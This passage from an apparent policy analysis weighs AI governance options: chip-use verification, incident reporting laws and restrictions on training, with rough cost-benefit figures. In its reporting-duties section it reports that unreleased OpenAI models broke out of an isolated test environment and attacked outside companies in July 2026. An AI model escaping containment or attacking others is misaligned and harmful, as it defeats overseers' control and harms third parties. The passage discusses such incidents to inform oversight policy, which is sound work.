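Six of their 23 recommendations concern ways to check how other companies or countries use their chips. A device that records a data centre's power use might show whether it is training a model, without revealing anything about the model. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of calculations to check that the owner described them honestly. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, answer a single question about compliance and then erase what it had seen. None of these methods is ready, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them.

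To speed this up, IFP wants government and industry to provide chips that researchers can test and try to tamper with. One proposal is a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their chips and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for catching others. IFP also wants a complete data centre that outsiders can verify, and intelligence agencies that can find large foreign clusters without their owners' cooperation. Otherwise, it warns, governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on mass inspections or shut down data centres.

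These measures cost little compared with what the AI industry spends. A test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body of AI experts. That is about a hundredth of one per cent of what four technology companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. But the 23 recommendations also include tighter export controls, which are very expensive for businesses and do serious diplomatic harm.

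Monitoring can keep a government informed about where chips are, but no amount of funding will enable it to stop researchers from finding methods that need fewer of them. The option to restrict training will therefore keep losing value, though more slowly than it would without monitoring.

### Reporting duties

Reporting duties cost companies more than government research does, but far less than a ban on training. They mainly help by making governments more likely to recognise a danger in time. With L1 at 0.5, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 1.92, almost as much as the restriction costs.

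Much of what governments need to know happens before companies release a model. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside companies. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress the same month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Another bill would require reports about internal models that can substantially speed up AI research.

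IFP supports legally requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks and what has gone wrong. It would let companies decide what to publish about their methods, which also makes followers less likely to learn from the reports how to train a similar model with less compute.

Falling leverage is only a small part of the case for reporting duties. Pilz and colleagues expect only the largest spenders to have a new capability at first, and those companies will remain easy to identify. A reporting law passed in two years would still reach them. The reason to pass it sooner is that governments need the information to decide whether anything stricter is justified, and they can't recover what they miss in those two years.

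### Restricting training now

The timing argument gives the least support to a broad restriction on training, because such a restriction does so much harm if the danger turns out not to be real. If c is 5 instead of 2, waiting saves 4.5, and the government should wait even if its leverage will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The same fall would justify acting early if c were 2.

The result changes if the possible harm is much greater. With H at 1,000 and c still at 5, acting now is better even if leverage falls only to 0.5. Scher and colleagues think the harm could be human extinction and that even a 10% chance of it is unacceptable, so in their view almost any sacrifice to prevent it would be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that calculations with near-infinite harms tend to produce absurd conclusions, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable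 people can reject. More accurate estimates of algorithmic efficiency won't settle that disagreement.

Gan estimates the costs and benefits of slowing down. In his scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first and then following the original schedule reduces that chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. Almost anyone who believed those figures would accept the trade. But the 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, and someone who starts from 1% would expect a much smaller benefit for a similar loss of value.

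Restrictions would also block more harmless uses of chips now than after a few years of preparation, because inspectors don't yet have the tools to prevent only the dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor China is ready to agree to a halt. They offer a staged version of their treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds limits on training only as political support grows.
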